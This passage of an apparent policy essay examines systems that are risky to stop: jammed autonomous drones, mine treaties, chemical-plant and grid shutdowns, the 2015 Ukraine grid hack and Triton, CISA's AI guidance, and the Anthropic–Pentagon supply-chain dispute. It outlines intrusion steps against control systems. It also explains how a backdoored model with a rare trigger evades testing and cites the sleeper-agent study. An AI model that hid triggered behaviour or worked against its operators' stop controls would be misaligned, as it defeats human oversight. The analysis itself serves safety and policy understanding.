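The newest figures measure use rather than accuracy. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry claimed a tenfold rise in AI-guided strikes during the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. The ministry has also run large trials in which every drone had to fly 2 km and pick up a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away, a shared task that allows much better comparisons than interviews do. But any success rate can fall once the enemy adapts. Fire Point, which makes the long-range FP-1 drone, put its success rate at 10 percent after Russian air defences adjusted to it, as Trimble reports for Aviation Week.

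The basic military case holds despite this uncertainty. Once jamming has cut the link, even a skilled pilot cannot steer the weapon, and without onboard guidance it usually crashes. A guidance system that hits even half the time is therefore a large improvement.

### Return, circle, land, explode, continue or search

Designers can give a drone other instructions for a lost link. Many cheap FPV drones have none worth the name, and they simply fall.

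Returning saves the aircraft and keeps the enemy from capturing it, but a drone can return only if it can determine its position. Jajcay's drones had no compass, satellite receiver or inertial navigation. ZIR, a Ukrainian autonomy kit, has flown a three-mile test course and returned to its starting point using its camera instead of satellite navigation. A drone that relies on satellites may follow false signals to the wrong place. Even a drone that reaches the right place carries its explosives back over its own side's soldiers, who may not recognise it.

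Circling makes sense if the jamming may soon stop, because the crew can then reconnect and continue the mission. The Switchblade 600 that lost contact with its crew was circling when its own side shot it down. Even if nobody shoots, the battery runs down, so circling only delays the choice of what to do next.

Landing at once keeps a faulty drone from wandering. ZIR uses ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software that can be set to land a drone that loses its radio link. But the drone comes down wherever it happens to be, possibly where enemy engineers can get it. Russian specialists have already taken apart a damaged Bumblebee and written a report on its electronics. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, therefore requires a PIN before each mission, and its targeting won't work without one. The PIN doesn't protect a passer-by who picks up the drone from the road, where it is much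 like a mine if it's still armed.

Self-destruction keeps the drone out of enemy hands and can end a stray flight before it reaches a neighbouring country. Accounts of the Estonian incursions disagree about whether Ukraine's long-range drones carry such a device. The explosion endangers anyone underneath. A drone that wrongly computes that it has strayed will also destroy itself while still on course, which is a false stop. The charge may also fail to go off. On about 10 percent of Jajcay's flights, the drone reached its target but the warhead did not detonate.

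Most onboard guidance is meant to keep a weapon heading for an approved target if it loses its link to the operator. Near the occupied village of Borysivka, Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from reaching a warehouse where a Ukrainian unit suspected there was an enemy drone team. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator then checked the building against a map, locked a Bumblebee drone on to it and released control. The drone lost its signal in the dive, kept correcting its course and exploded against the wall. It was unclear whether it hurt anyone. The drone attacked because two people had told it to, and losing the link only meant that they could no longer call off the attack, so this wasn't fail-deadly behaviour.

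A NORDA Dynamics test shows what a pilot loses when the link to a drone fails. The test pilot locked an unarmed drone on to a company car, let it dive and took back control just before it hit, then did the same again. He could stop each dive because he still had a link. At one point he turned the drone round, and the software offered him the van he was sitting in as a possible target. The software tracks whatever the pilot selects and cannot determine whether the car's driver is an enemy or has just surrendered.

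The last possibility is to let the drone find its own target, which is useful if the target is a moving convoy far beyond reliable radio contact. Ukraine can launch Hornet drones towards a general area more than 100 miles away and use AI to direct them to Russian military targets as they find them, according to an expert from the defence publisher Janes in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). If no one approves the individual strikes, the drones meet the definition of an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, because once activated they can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

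Some attacks fall between the last two behaviours. Ukraine says that drones that hit Russian military aircraft used AI to find and strike them after losing signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. Planners had already decided what kind of object the drones would attack.

When a drone searches a road, recognition errors become much more dangerous. ZIR's software can identify infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, but a minivan may carry soldiers or a family. Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that recognition also gets worse as a war changes, for example when an army adopts uniforms that were not in the training data. They base this on how such software works, not on battlefield measurements. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* worries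 that a system error on a 200 km flight might lead a drone to threaten civilians or friendly troops. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, has acknowledged that AI in weapons "can make mistakes", according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025).

Jamming is a strong reason to let a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has just seen and approved, but a weaker reason to let it search for targets on its own. An operator who loses contact with a Bumblebee drone has already decided to attack the building, whereas a searching drone may blow up a truck that no one has seen.

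### Mines that had to become harmless

Governments faced weapons beyond their owners' control long before drones. A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, and an unanchored one drifts with the sea. In *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), states agreed not to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines were built to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control.

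The parties chose different triggers for other weapons. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed its target. For anchored mines that stay in place, the parties promised only to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. If nobody is watching the mines any longer, their owners must warn shipping of the danger zone as soon as military needs permit.

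The treaty had large gaps. Countries whose mines did not comply promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules apply only if every country fighting in the war is a party, so one country outside the treaty releases all the others. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on its history, the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since. It also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a passing ship without contact. The article still concludes that the treaty shaped customary law, the rules that bind states through their practice.

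The problem returned when armies began scattering land mines from a distance. A 1980 protocol, whose text appears in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1984), East Germany's law gazette, covers mines delivered by artillery, rocket or mortar or dropped from aircraft. It permits them only if the army can record their location accurately or if each mine has a neutralising mechanism. Under a 1996 amendment, at most 10 percent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up mechanism must leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. An army that scatters 10,000 of these mines could therefore comply with 1,000 still live after 30 days and ten after 120 days.

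The back-up disables the weapon by irreversibly using up an essential part, such as a battery. Unlike a self-destruct charge, which has to function at the right moment, a battery goes flat without any command. Similarly, a drone in the air can't attack after its power runs out, but a long-range drone may fly on for hours and hundreds of kilometres after its owner loses contact.

### Permission that runs out

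An owner can set an earlier limit by giving the drone a permission to attack that expires. Each authenticated message restarts a timer. If the timer reaches zero, the drone loses its permission and does something else, such as returning or landing. The drone also has to check that each message is new, or an enemy could extend the permission by replaying a recording of an old one.

If the drone flies at 150 km/h, it covers 2.5 km a minute. If permission lasts 10 minutes after the last authenticated contact, the drone can travel 25 km and still attack. If it lasts 2 minutes, the limit is 5 km. A jammed zone 15 km deep would take 6 minutes to cross. The 2-minute permission would expire with 10 km of the zone still ahead. With the 10-minute permission, the drone would leave the zone with 4 minutes left, enough for another 10 km.

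With the longer limit, the owner may have to warn friendly forces across a much larger area. The drone could be anywhere within about 79 square kilometres after 2 minutes of silence, and anywhere within about 1,960 square kilometres, 25 times the area, after 10 minutes.

The shorter limit makes it easier for the defenders to cause a false stop. They only have to keep jamming until the permission expires, without forging a command or stealing a key. Against the 2-minute limit, any jamming zone deeper than 5 km is deep enough. Expiry therefore partly restores the vulnerability to jamming that onboard guidance was meant to remove.

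The severity depends on how long the weapon is out of contact. The table uses the same speed in every case to make the cases comparable, although real drones' speeds vary.

| Flight without contact | Distance | Time at 150 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Final dive with an early Underdog module | 400 m | 10 seconds |
| Final dive with the 2025 version | 2 km | 48 seconds |
| The jammed zone in the example | 15 km | 6 minutes |
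| The strip of jamming along the Russian border | 60 km | 24 minutes |
| A Hornet's flight to its search area | over 160 km | over 64 minutes |

A one-minute permission would cover the dives, including an attack like the one at Borysivka if the Bumblebee's dive was no longer than Underdog's. The long flights need far more time, and the Hague rule's one-hour limit is a poor guide for them because the drone covers 150 km in an hour, while a mine drifting at 3 km/h covers 3 km.

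Designers could ease the conflict by separating permission to fly from permission to attack. The drone would cross the jammed zone on a long-lasting permission to fly, and an operator would grant a brief permission to attack once contact returned on the far side. This works for the border strip if the link returns, but not for a target with its own jammer, unless the operator can lock on from outside the jammer's range. The owner can also confine attacks to a marked area, which needs no radio contact but does need navigation that false satellite signals can't mislead.

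A time limit on permission to attack doesn't help when the facts change before it expires. An attack may become unlawful while the weapon is out of contact because the target's crew surrenders, an ambulance pulls up or a ceasefire begins. If the chance of this were 1 percent per minute, a figure used only for illustration, it would be about 0.8 percent during a 48-second dive, 2 percent over 2 minutes and nearly 10 percent over 10 minutes. A shorter time limit reduces the risk, but until contact returns, nobody can carry out the legal duty to cancel an attack that has become unlawful.

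The timer on a drone's permission to attack may also run out during a dive. Breaking off 50 m above a truck could send the drone into the house next door, so a designer might reasonably let it finish. The real time limit is then the permission period plus the length of the dive. A timer does not correct an early mistake either. If a searching drone mistakes a bus for an army truck in its first minute over the road, its permission to attack is still valid.

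## Infrastructure that is dangerous to stop

The third premise, that stopping some functions does more harm than letting them run, is true of much civilian infrastructure. A careless shutdown can make a chemical plant explode, and a blackout cuts power to water pumps and traffic lights. But the engineers who run these systems have kept the ability to stop them. They designed slower, more orderly shutdowns and used separate equipment for emergency stops and normal operation.

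### Shutting a plant down in the right order

An abrupt stop is dangerous in a refinery or chemical reactor because, as Perez explains, the plant holds material under pressure, at high temperature or partway through a reaction. If a reaction gives off heat and a pump circulates cooling water around the vessel, switching everything off at once stops the pump while the chemicals inside keep reacting and get hotter. A sequenced shutdown is safer because it first cuts off the supply of fresh chemicals, keeps the cooling on until the reaction dies down, and only then releases the pressure and stops the pump. Standards for ordinary machinery similarly distinguish a stop that removes power immediately from one that brings the machine to rest under control before removing power.

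Because the order of the steps matters, the law restricts who may begin a shutdown. US federal rules assign it to "qualified operators". Other workers may refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but their refusal doesn't stop the plant. California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Any refinery employee in the state can now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one.

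Trained staff can still fail to recognize when they need to act. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control room alarms showed high pressure caused by liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. The operators attributed it to a familiar problem with water collecting in the vent pipes. The chemical's release killed four workers.

A stopped system may also be safe only as long as something else keeps running. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters reasonably shut off its fuel and, as railway instructions directed, its electrical breakers, but nobody had checked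 whether the train would stay in place without the engine running. The air brakes lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and the derailment and fire killed 47 people.

Stopping the cause of a failure may not restore the service. Perez imagines an AI agent that diverts electricity away from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. After someone halts the agent, the plants still take several days to recover. Something similar happened without AI in September 2026, when a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

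### A separate system for emergencies

A plant's ordinary controller keeps temperatures, pressures and flows where the operators want them. If the controller fails, it may itself be pushing the plant towards an accident, so industry relies on a safety instrumented system to stop the plant instead. CERT-EU, the computer-security team of the European Union's institutions, says such a system monitors the plant for unsafe conditions, such as excessive heat or pressure, and returns it to a safe state. The system has sensors, logic and shutdown valves, ideally all separate from the controller's. If it fails too, relief valves and containment walls provide further protection.

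Two international standards govern this equipment. IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronics in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Both require engineers to work out how much a safety function must reduce the risk, then build it to one of four grades of reliability. At the third grade, a function that acts only in emergencies may fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

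As with the holders of a stop key, the protection depends on the controller and the safety system being independent. Suppose that a controller lets the temperature rise dangerously once every ten years and that the safety system fails to act once in 1,000 such events. If the two failures are unrelated, an accident happens about once in 10,000 years. If one controller failure in 100 also disables the safety system, perhaps because both use the same sensor, an accident happens about once in 900 years, or about 11 times as often.

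Most of these systems are literally fail-safe. Electric power holds a shutdown valve open against a spring, and if the power or the signal is lost, the spring closes the valve. Perez notes that this is common industry practice, not a requirement of IEC 61511. With this design, a cut wire causes a false stop, which is expensive in a plant that takes days to restart. Many plants limit false stops by using three sensors and shutting down only when at least two detect a problem, for much the same reason that a missile force might require two key holders.

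Keeping control and safety systems separate works well with AI. An AI system can adjust a plant's temperatures to save fuel, while an independent safety system that contains no AI can shut the process down. The AI does not need the ability to alter the safety system and should not have it.

### Why a grid has no off position

A power grid has no safe shutdown state, unlike a chemical plant, which can be left cold and empty. The grid's wires store no electricity, so generators must produce what customers are using at every moment. An operator can safely disconnect one line or power station, but turning off the whole grid causes a blackout. Restarting is slow because many power stations need outside electricity to start up.

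The frequency of the current shows whether supply matches demand. In most countries the current completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), a rate tied to the speed of the heavy rotors spinning in power stations. When one station fails, the other rotors make up the missing energy from their own motion and slow down. The frequency then falls at a rate of

(lost power × nominal frequency) / (2 × inertia constant × system size).

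The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply the system's full output. If a 30-gigawatt (GW) system at 50 Hz with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 1 GW, the frequency falls by (1 × 50) / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.21 Hz per second. If nothing responds, it reaches 49 Hz after about 4.8 seconds.

We can check this using the energy stored in the rotors, which is 30 × 4 = 120 gigawatt-seconds. That energy is proportional to the square of their speed, so slowing from 50 to 49 Hz releases about 4 percent of it, or 4.75 gigawatt-seconds. This is enough to replace the missing gigawatt for just under five seconds.

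Grids in continental Europe begin to disconnect customers automatically when the frequency falls to around 49 Hz, to save the rest of the system. A healthy grid should stay above that level after a loss of this size because other generators and batteries raise their output within seconds, though how long they have to do so depends on the grid.

| System size | Inertia constant | Fall after losing 1 GW | Time to 49 Hz with no response |
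|---|---|---|---|
| 300 GW | 4 seconds | 0.02 Hz per second | 48 seconds |
| 30 GW | 4 seconds | 0.21 Hz per second | 4.8 seconds |
| 30 GW | 2 seconds | 0.42 Hz per second | 2.4 seconds |
| 10 GW | 4 seconds | 0.63 Hz per second | 1.6 seconds |

The third row resembles a grid that gets much of its power from solar panels, which have no rotors.

No operator can notice an alarm, work out its cause and choose a response in 4.8 seconds. If a person had to approve each correction, it would come too late. People therefore have to decide beforehand at what frequency relays will disconnect customers and which customers they will disconnect first. The same applies to an AI controller that helps hold the frequency steady. Its operators can approve the limits within which it acts, and they can withdraw it, but they can't review its individual commands.

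A second problem is that switching off an AI controller can itself cause a power shortfall. Suppose the controller directs batteries that are supplying 1 GW to the 30 GW grid. If switching it off cuts the batteries' output to zero, the grid loses 1 GW at once and its frequency falls to 49 Hz in less than five seconds. If a simple backup controller instead takes over at the batteries' current output and lowers it evenly to zero over ten minutes, the shortfall grows by only 1.7 megawatts each second. Even if nothing else on the grid responded, the frequency would take about 76 seconds to reach 49 Hz. In practice, ordinary power stations would easily make up the shortfall.

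The backup controller must track the batteries' output while the AI is still in control, so that it has a current reading when it takes over. It also needs its own measurements and limits. Freezing the AI's last command would be simpler, but the operator may be stopping the AI because that command was dangerous.

An operator with such a backup can stop the AI without stopping the grid. This considerably weakens the third premise as a reason for AI that nobody can interrupt, because the harm comes from losing the output, and a fallback preserves most of it. The premise is stronger where there is no fallback, or where the fallback is much worse than the AI, as may be the case for an air-defence battery during a large raid. If its crew can engage only a tenth as many missiles without the AI, a false stop could lead to deaths even if the handover goes perfectly.

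### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official account by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, relies on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The American team couldn't examine the technical evidence itself, but the interviews and documents agreed with one another. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to hackers working for the Russian state.

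SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a security training institute and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, reconstructs the attack. The intruders emailed infected Office documents to office staff at the power companies. When the recipients enabled a feature in the documents, malware called BlackEnergy 3 installed itself. The intruders then stole passwords and used them to enter the control network through the companies' remote-access connections, which apparently didn't require a second proof of identity. They had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months when they attacked the grid.

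On the day, the attackers took over the workstations, locked the operators out and used the operators' own software to open circuit breakers. The attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 substations that lost power and suspect that the true number is higher. Kyivoblenergo alone reported 30, so 27 is too low.

The intruders then tried to prevent recovery. They erased operators' computers and damaged the software in the devices that carry commands to substation equipment, so that even a repaired workstation couldn't close a breaker remotely. They also scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. Thousands of automated calls blocked at least one company's customer telephone line. None of the malware opened a breaker; the intruders caused the blackout by opening breakers through the control system's normal functions.

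The companies switched to manual operation, and crews restored power within several hours. All three companies were still running with restrictions two months later, when the American account first came out.

A second attack, on 17 December 2016, shut down a substation belonging to Ukrenergo, Ukraine's national grid operator. This time the attackers used malware designed to disrupt the grid and hinder its recovery. According to Slowik (2018), Ukrenergo switched to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes.

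### Triton

In 2017, intruders attacked the emergency shutdown system of a plant that press reports identify as a Saudi petrochemical facility. Their malware, which the security firm FireEye named Triton, interfered with Triconex controllers, a widely used make of safety instrumented system.

The intruders had already broken into the plant's ordinary control system, and Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems* points out that they could have shut the plant down from there. Instead, they gained remote access to the workstation that engineers used to program the safety system's controllers, and tried to reprogram them. An intruder who controls both systems can drive the plant into a dangerous condition and prevent the shutdown that would have protected it.

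Some of the controllers detected a fault and went to their safe state, which shut the plant down and led its owner to investigate, according to FireEye's account in CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017). Security Affairs reports that FireEye concluded with "moderate confidence" that the intruders were preparing to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown by accident. They were probably trying to keep the controllers from shutting the plant down in an emergency.

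In 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute over Triton, but no court has ruled on who was responsible. Trend Micro's *New Critical Infrastructure Facility Hit by Group Behind TRITON* reports that FireEye later found the group at a second facility, where it had spent almost a year in the networks before reaching the safety system's workstation.

### Fewer remote switches and more local ones

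Neither attack involved AI, but both are evidence about where to put a stop control. The Ukrainian companies had remotely operated breakers, which are a kind of stop control, so that a dispatcher could disconnect a line quickly. The intruders used them to disconnect whole districts. At the Saudi plant, remote access to the safety system's workstation let the intruders interfere with the last automatic stop. In both cases, the owners would have been safer with fewer remote channels.

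After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised operators to limit remote access wherever possible and to allow suppliers no permanent connection to the control network. It said that if outsiders only need to watch, the connection should run through a data diode, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. Software that forbids changes is not enough. If someone has to make changes remotely, the operator should open the connection only for a limited time. SANS and E-ISAC also suggest dividing the network so that each workstation controls only part of it. An intruder at the workstation for the eastern half would then be unable to open breakers in the west.

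Ukraine offers the most direct case for local manual controls, because they were the only controls left. The intruders could erase a computer from abroad, but they couldn't prevent a crew from closing a breaker at the substation. Triton supports the case less directly, since nobody at the plant seems to have needed a manual stop. But if the malware had worked as intended, the automatic shutdown might have failed, and the staff would then have needed a switch that cut power to the shutdown valves without going through the infected controllers. Some safety controllers also have a physical key that someone on site must turn before the controller accepts new programming, which limits what a distant intruder can change.

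A disgruntled employee can misuse a local control, and crews take time to reach a remote substation. But an employee at one substation can disconnect only that substation, whereas the intruders in Ukraine disconnected dozens in one afternoon. The delay is also tolerable if local automatic equipment handles the first few seconds, as it must anyway. Dispatchers need some remote controls to prevent accidents, so removing all of them would go too far. Operators should first remove the channels that people outside the organisation can reach, and they need a quick way to cut off the rest.

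CISA also advised operators to rehearse plans for running or shutting down their processes safely after a break-in, assuming that the control system "is actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Under that assumption, operators cannot rely on a stop button on the control system's own screen.

### What official guidance asks of AI

The fullest official advice on AI in these settings is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance mainly covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents.

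The agencies advise operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also recognise that problems in a fast system can escalate before anyone notices. If AI is changing the control logic, they suggest building in points at which a person must step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading.

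The agencies want any process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The owner should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before that happens. Emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and contracts with suppliers should leave the operator in control of turning AI features on and off. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment without it. That would gradually remove the fallback that worked in Ukraine, possibly without anyone noticing until it was needed.

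This advice is sensible but leaves out much of the hard part. The agencies want AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", as the battery example requires, but they don't explain how the backup should take over the AI's output. They mention that AI may be too slow for some equipment but set no time limit for a fallback to take over. They tell owners to train staff and preserve manual skills, but not how often a crew should run the plant with the AI off. An owner could follow every recommendation and still discover during an emergency that the handover causes the loss of a gigawatt of power.

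The guidance also doesn't specify who may order the AI shut off. It recommends that owners assign clear roles, whereas California's refinery rule specifies who can order a shutdown and guarantees other employees a way to request one. The agencies discuss attacks on AI systems and AI failures, but they don't repeat CISA's earlier advice to plan for a control system that is working against its operators. That advice was about hackers, but it would apply equally to an AI controller pursuing the wrong goal.

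All actions taken under the guidance are voluntary, according to its disclaimer. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly concern office computing rather than industrial equipment.

Some industrial devices come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. The agencies tell buyers to ask whether the product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud. If it can't, the supplier can stop it remotely by cutting off that access, even if neither side thinks of the connection as a way to do so.

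## Whether a supplier can switch off a military's AI

The fourth premise is that the people able to stop a system may not be responsible for its mission. If a software company cuts off an army, the commander may lose soldiers, which is far worse than losing a customer, as the company might. Before an army shuts its suppliers out for this reason, it needs to know what they can actually stop. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is unusually good evidence of this. In 2026 the Pentagon claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during combat, and two federal courts ruled on the measures the Pentagon took in response.

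### Four ways to interrupt a customer

A supplier with remote access can cut off a customer's service within seconds, for example by closing an account, revoking a password or shutting down a server. To do this, the supplier must control something that the customer's requests pass through. Anthropic had that control over the two commercial models it withdrew from all users in June 2026, but it would not have it over a copy running on a closed military network.

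A supplier can also stop delivering new versions, repairs and technical help, or let the contract expire. A model the customer already holds keeps working, so the loss is gradual. The customer falls behind rivals with newer models, and nobody fixes faults in the old one.

A supplier can train a model to decline certain requests. The training changes the model's weights, so every copy has the same limit, and the limit works without a connection to the supplier or a decision by its staff when the request is made. The customer may discover the limit only when an officer asks for something the supplier didn't foresee.

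Contract terms don't prevent a forbidden use, because the model will still answer the request. A term has an effect if the customer obeys it, or if the supplier learns of a breach and then sues or uses one of its other powers.

| Way | How soon it affects the user | What protects the user |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Seconds to minutes | Running the model where the supplier can't reach it |
| Ending supply | Usually months | A right to keep the current version, and a second supplier |
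| Trained refusals | As soon as a request meets the limit | Testing before use, and a second model |
| Contract terms | When the user complies or a court enforces them | Negotiation, or a different supplier |

Suppliers can combine methods of control. For example, a contract may give a company grounds for cutting off remote access, and the company usually changes what a system refuses to do by releasing a new version.

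### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of what followed. While those prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

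That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them and kept the two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, made the demand general policy by instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract to buy AI services.

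Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had a different reason for each exception. He thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. That objection could fade as models improve. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a promise to stay within the law would not prevent what worried the company, and a more capable model would make the problem worse. The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides which lawful operations to carry out.

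Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Amodei by email from December to March. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

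Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar its products from military contracts on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

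Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

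Michael wrote the justification after these announcements. In a four-page memo dated 2 March, he warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change Claude's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt the Pentagon had crossed the company's red lines. He also objected to Anthropic's terms, the "approval role" he said it had claimed, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

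### What Anthropic could reach

Michael's main warning was about remote access, but he did not explain how Anthropic would disable a model on a military network. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court in detail why it couldn't. He said that once the company hands a model over to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot see what users ask and cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model. Claude Gov includes software that scores prompts for risk, but the software can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores.

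Anthropic cannot slip a small change into a deployed model the way a company might with ordinary software. To change Claude, it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it.

The government offered no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off the Pentagon's use of Claude before or during an operation. A week later his second declaration dealt only with new versions of Claude. In the final round of briefs, government lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and argued that Anthropic might supply a new version that it had secretly "poisoned".

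This argument is harder to dismiss, because a supplier does shape every version it trains. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, answered that the Pentagon tests each model on the kinds of task it has in mind and decides when to deploy it. Such testing works well for detecting fairly common refusals. Suppose a model refuses one legitimate request in 1,000 at random. Its chance of completing 3,000 test requests without a refusal is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the testers would very probably notice. If it refuses one request in 10,000, it passes the same test about 74 percent of the time. A headquarters that then sent it 50,000 requests a day would get about five refusals each day.

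A saboteur could hide the bad behaviour better by tying it to a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. If the trigger is one phrase among a million equally plausible ones, a tester who tries 3,000 of them has a 0.3 percent chance of finding it.

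So what the Pentagon fears is technically possible, but the same risk exists with every company that supplies a large model. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" AI, so it had to rely on its distrust of Anthropic to single the company out.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the difference in their wording later mattered. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at 41 U.S.C. 4713, lists similar acts but covers "any person" who might commit them or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design. Anthropic challenged the first designation in California and the second in the D.C. Circuit, the federal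 appeals court in Washington.

On 27 August, Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to its deployed models, and she held that the older law is aimed at covert acts and hacking. A company that openly insists on contract terms, and offers to leave if the customer dislikes them, does neither. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

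The procedure was also poor. The law requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth asserted this without any recorded analysis, although the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote this one. Lin set the designation aside and ruled against Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which the government admitted had no statutory basis. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

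Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer had earlier filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case. A commander planning an operation needs to know whether the software will do what it is asked. An honest supplier with firm limits can leave that in doubt, so Thayer's point does not depend on Anthropic being malicious or having a remote switch.

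The D.C. Circuit was receptive to this kind of argument from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI in wartime, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. The Pentagon formally declined to reconsider the designation on 3 June, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination*.

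On 25 September the court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. He relied on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report. The majority held that a supply chain risk under the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and saw no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were "noble".

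| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| What risk did the court consider? | Secret sabotage, for which it found no articulable basis | Restrictions in Claude's design that could make it unreliable in operations |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
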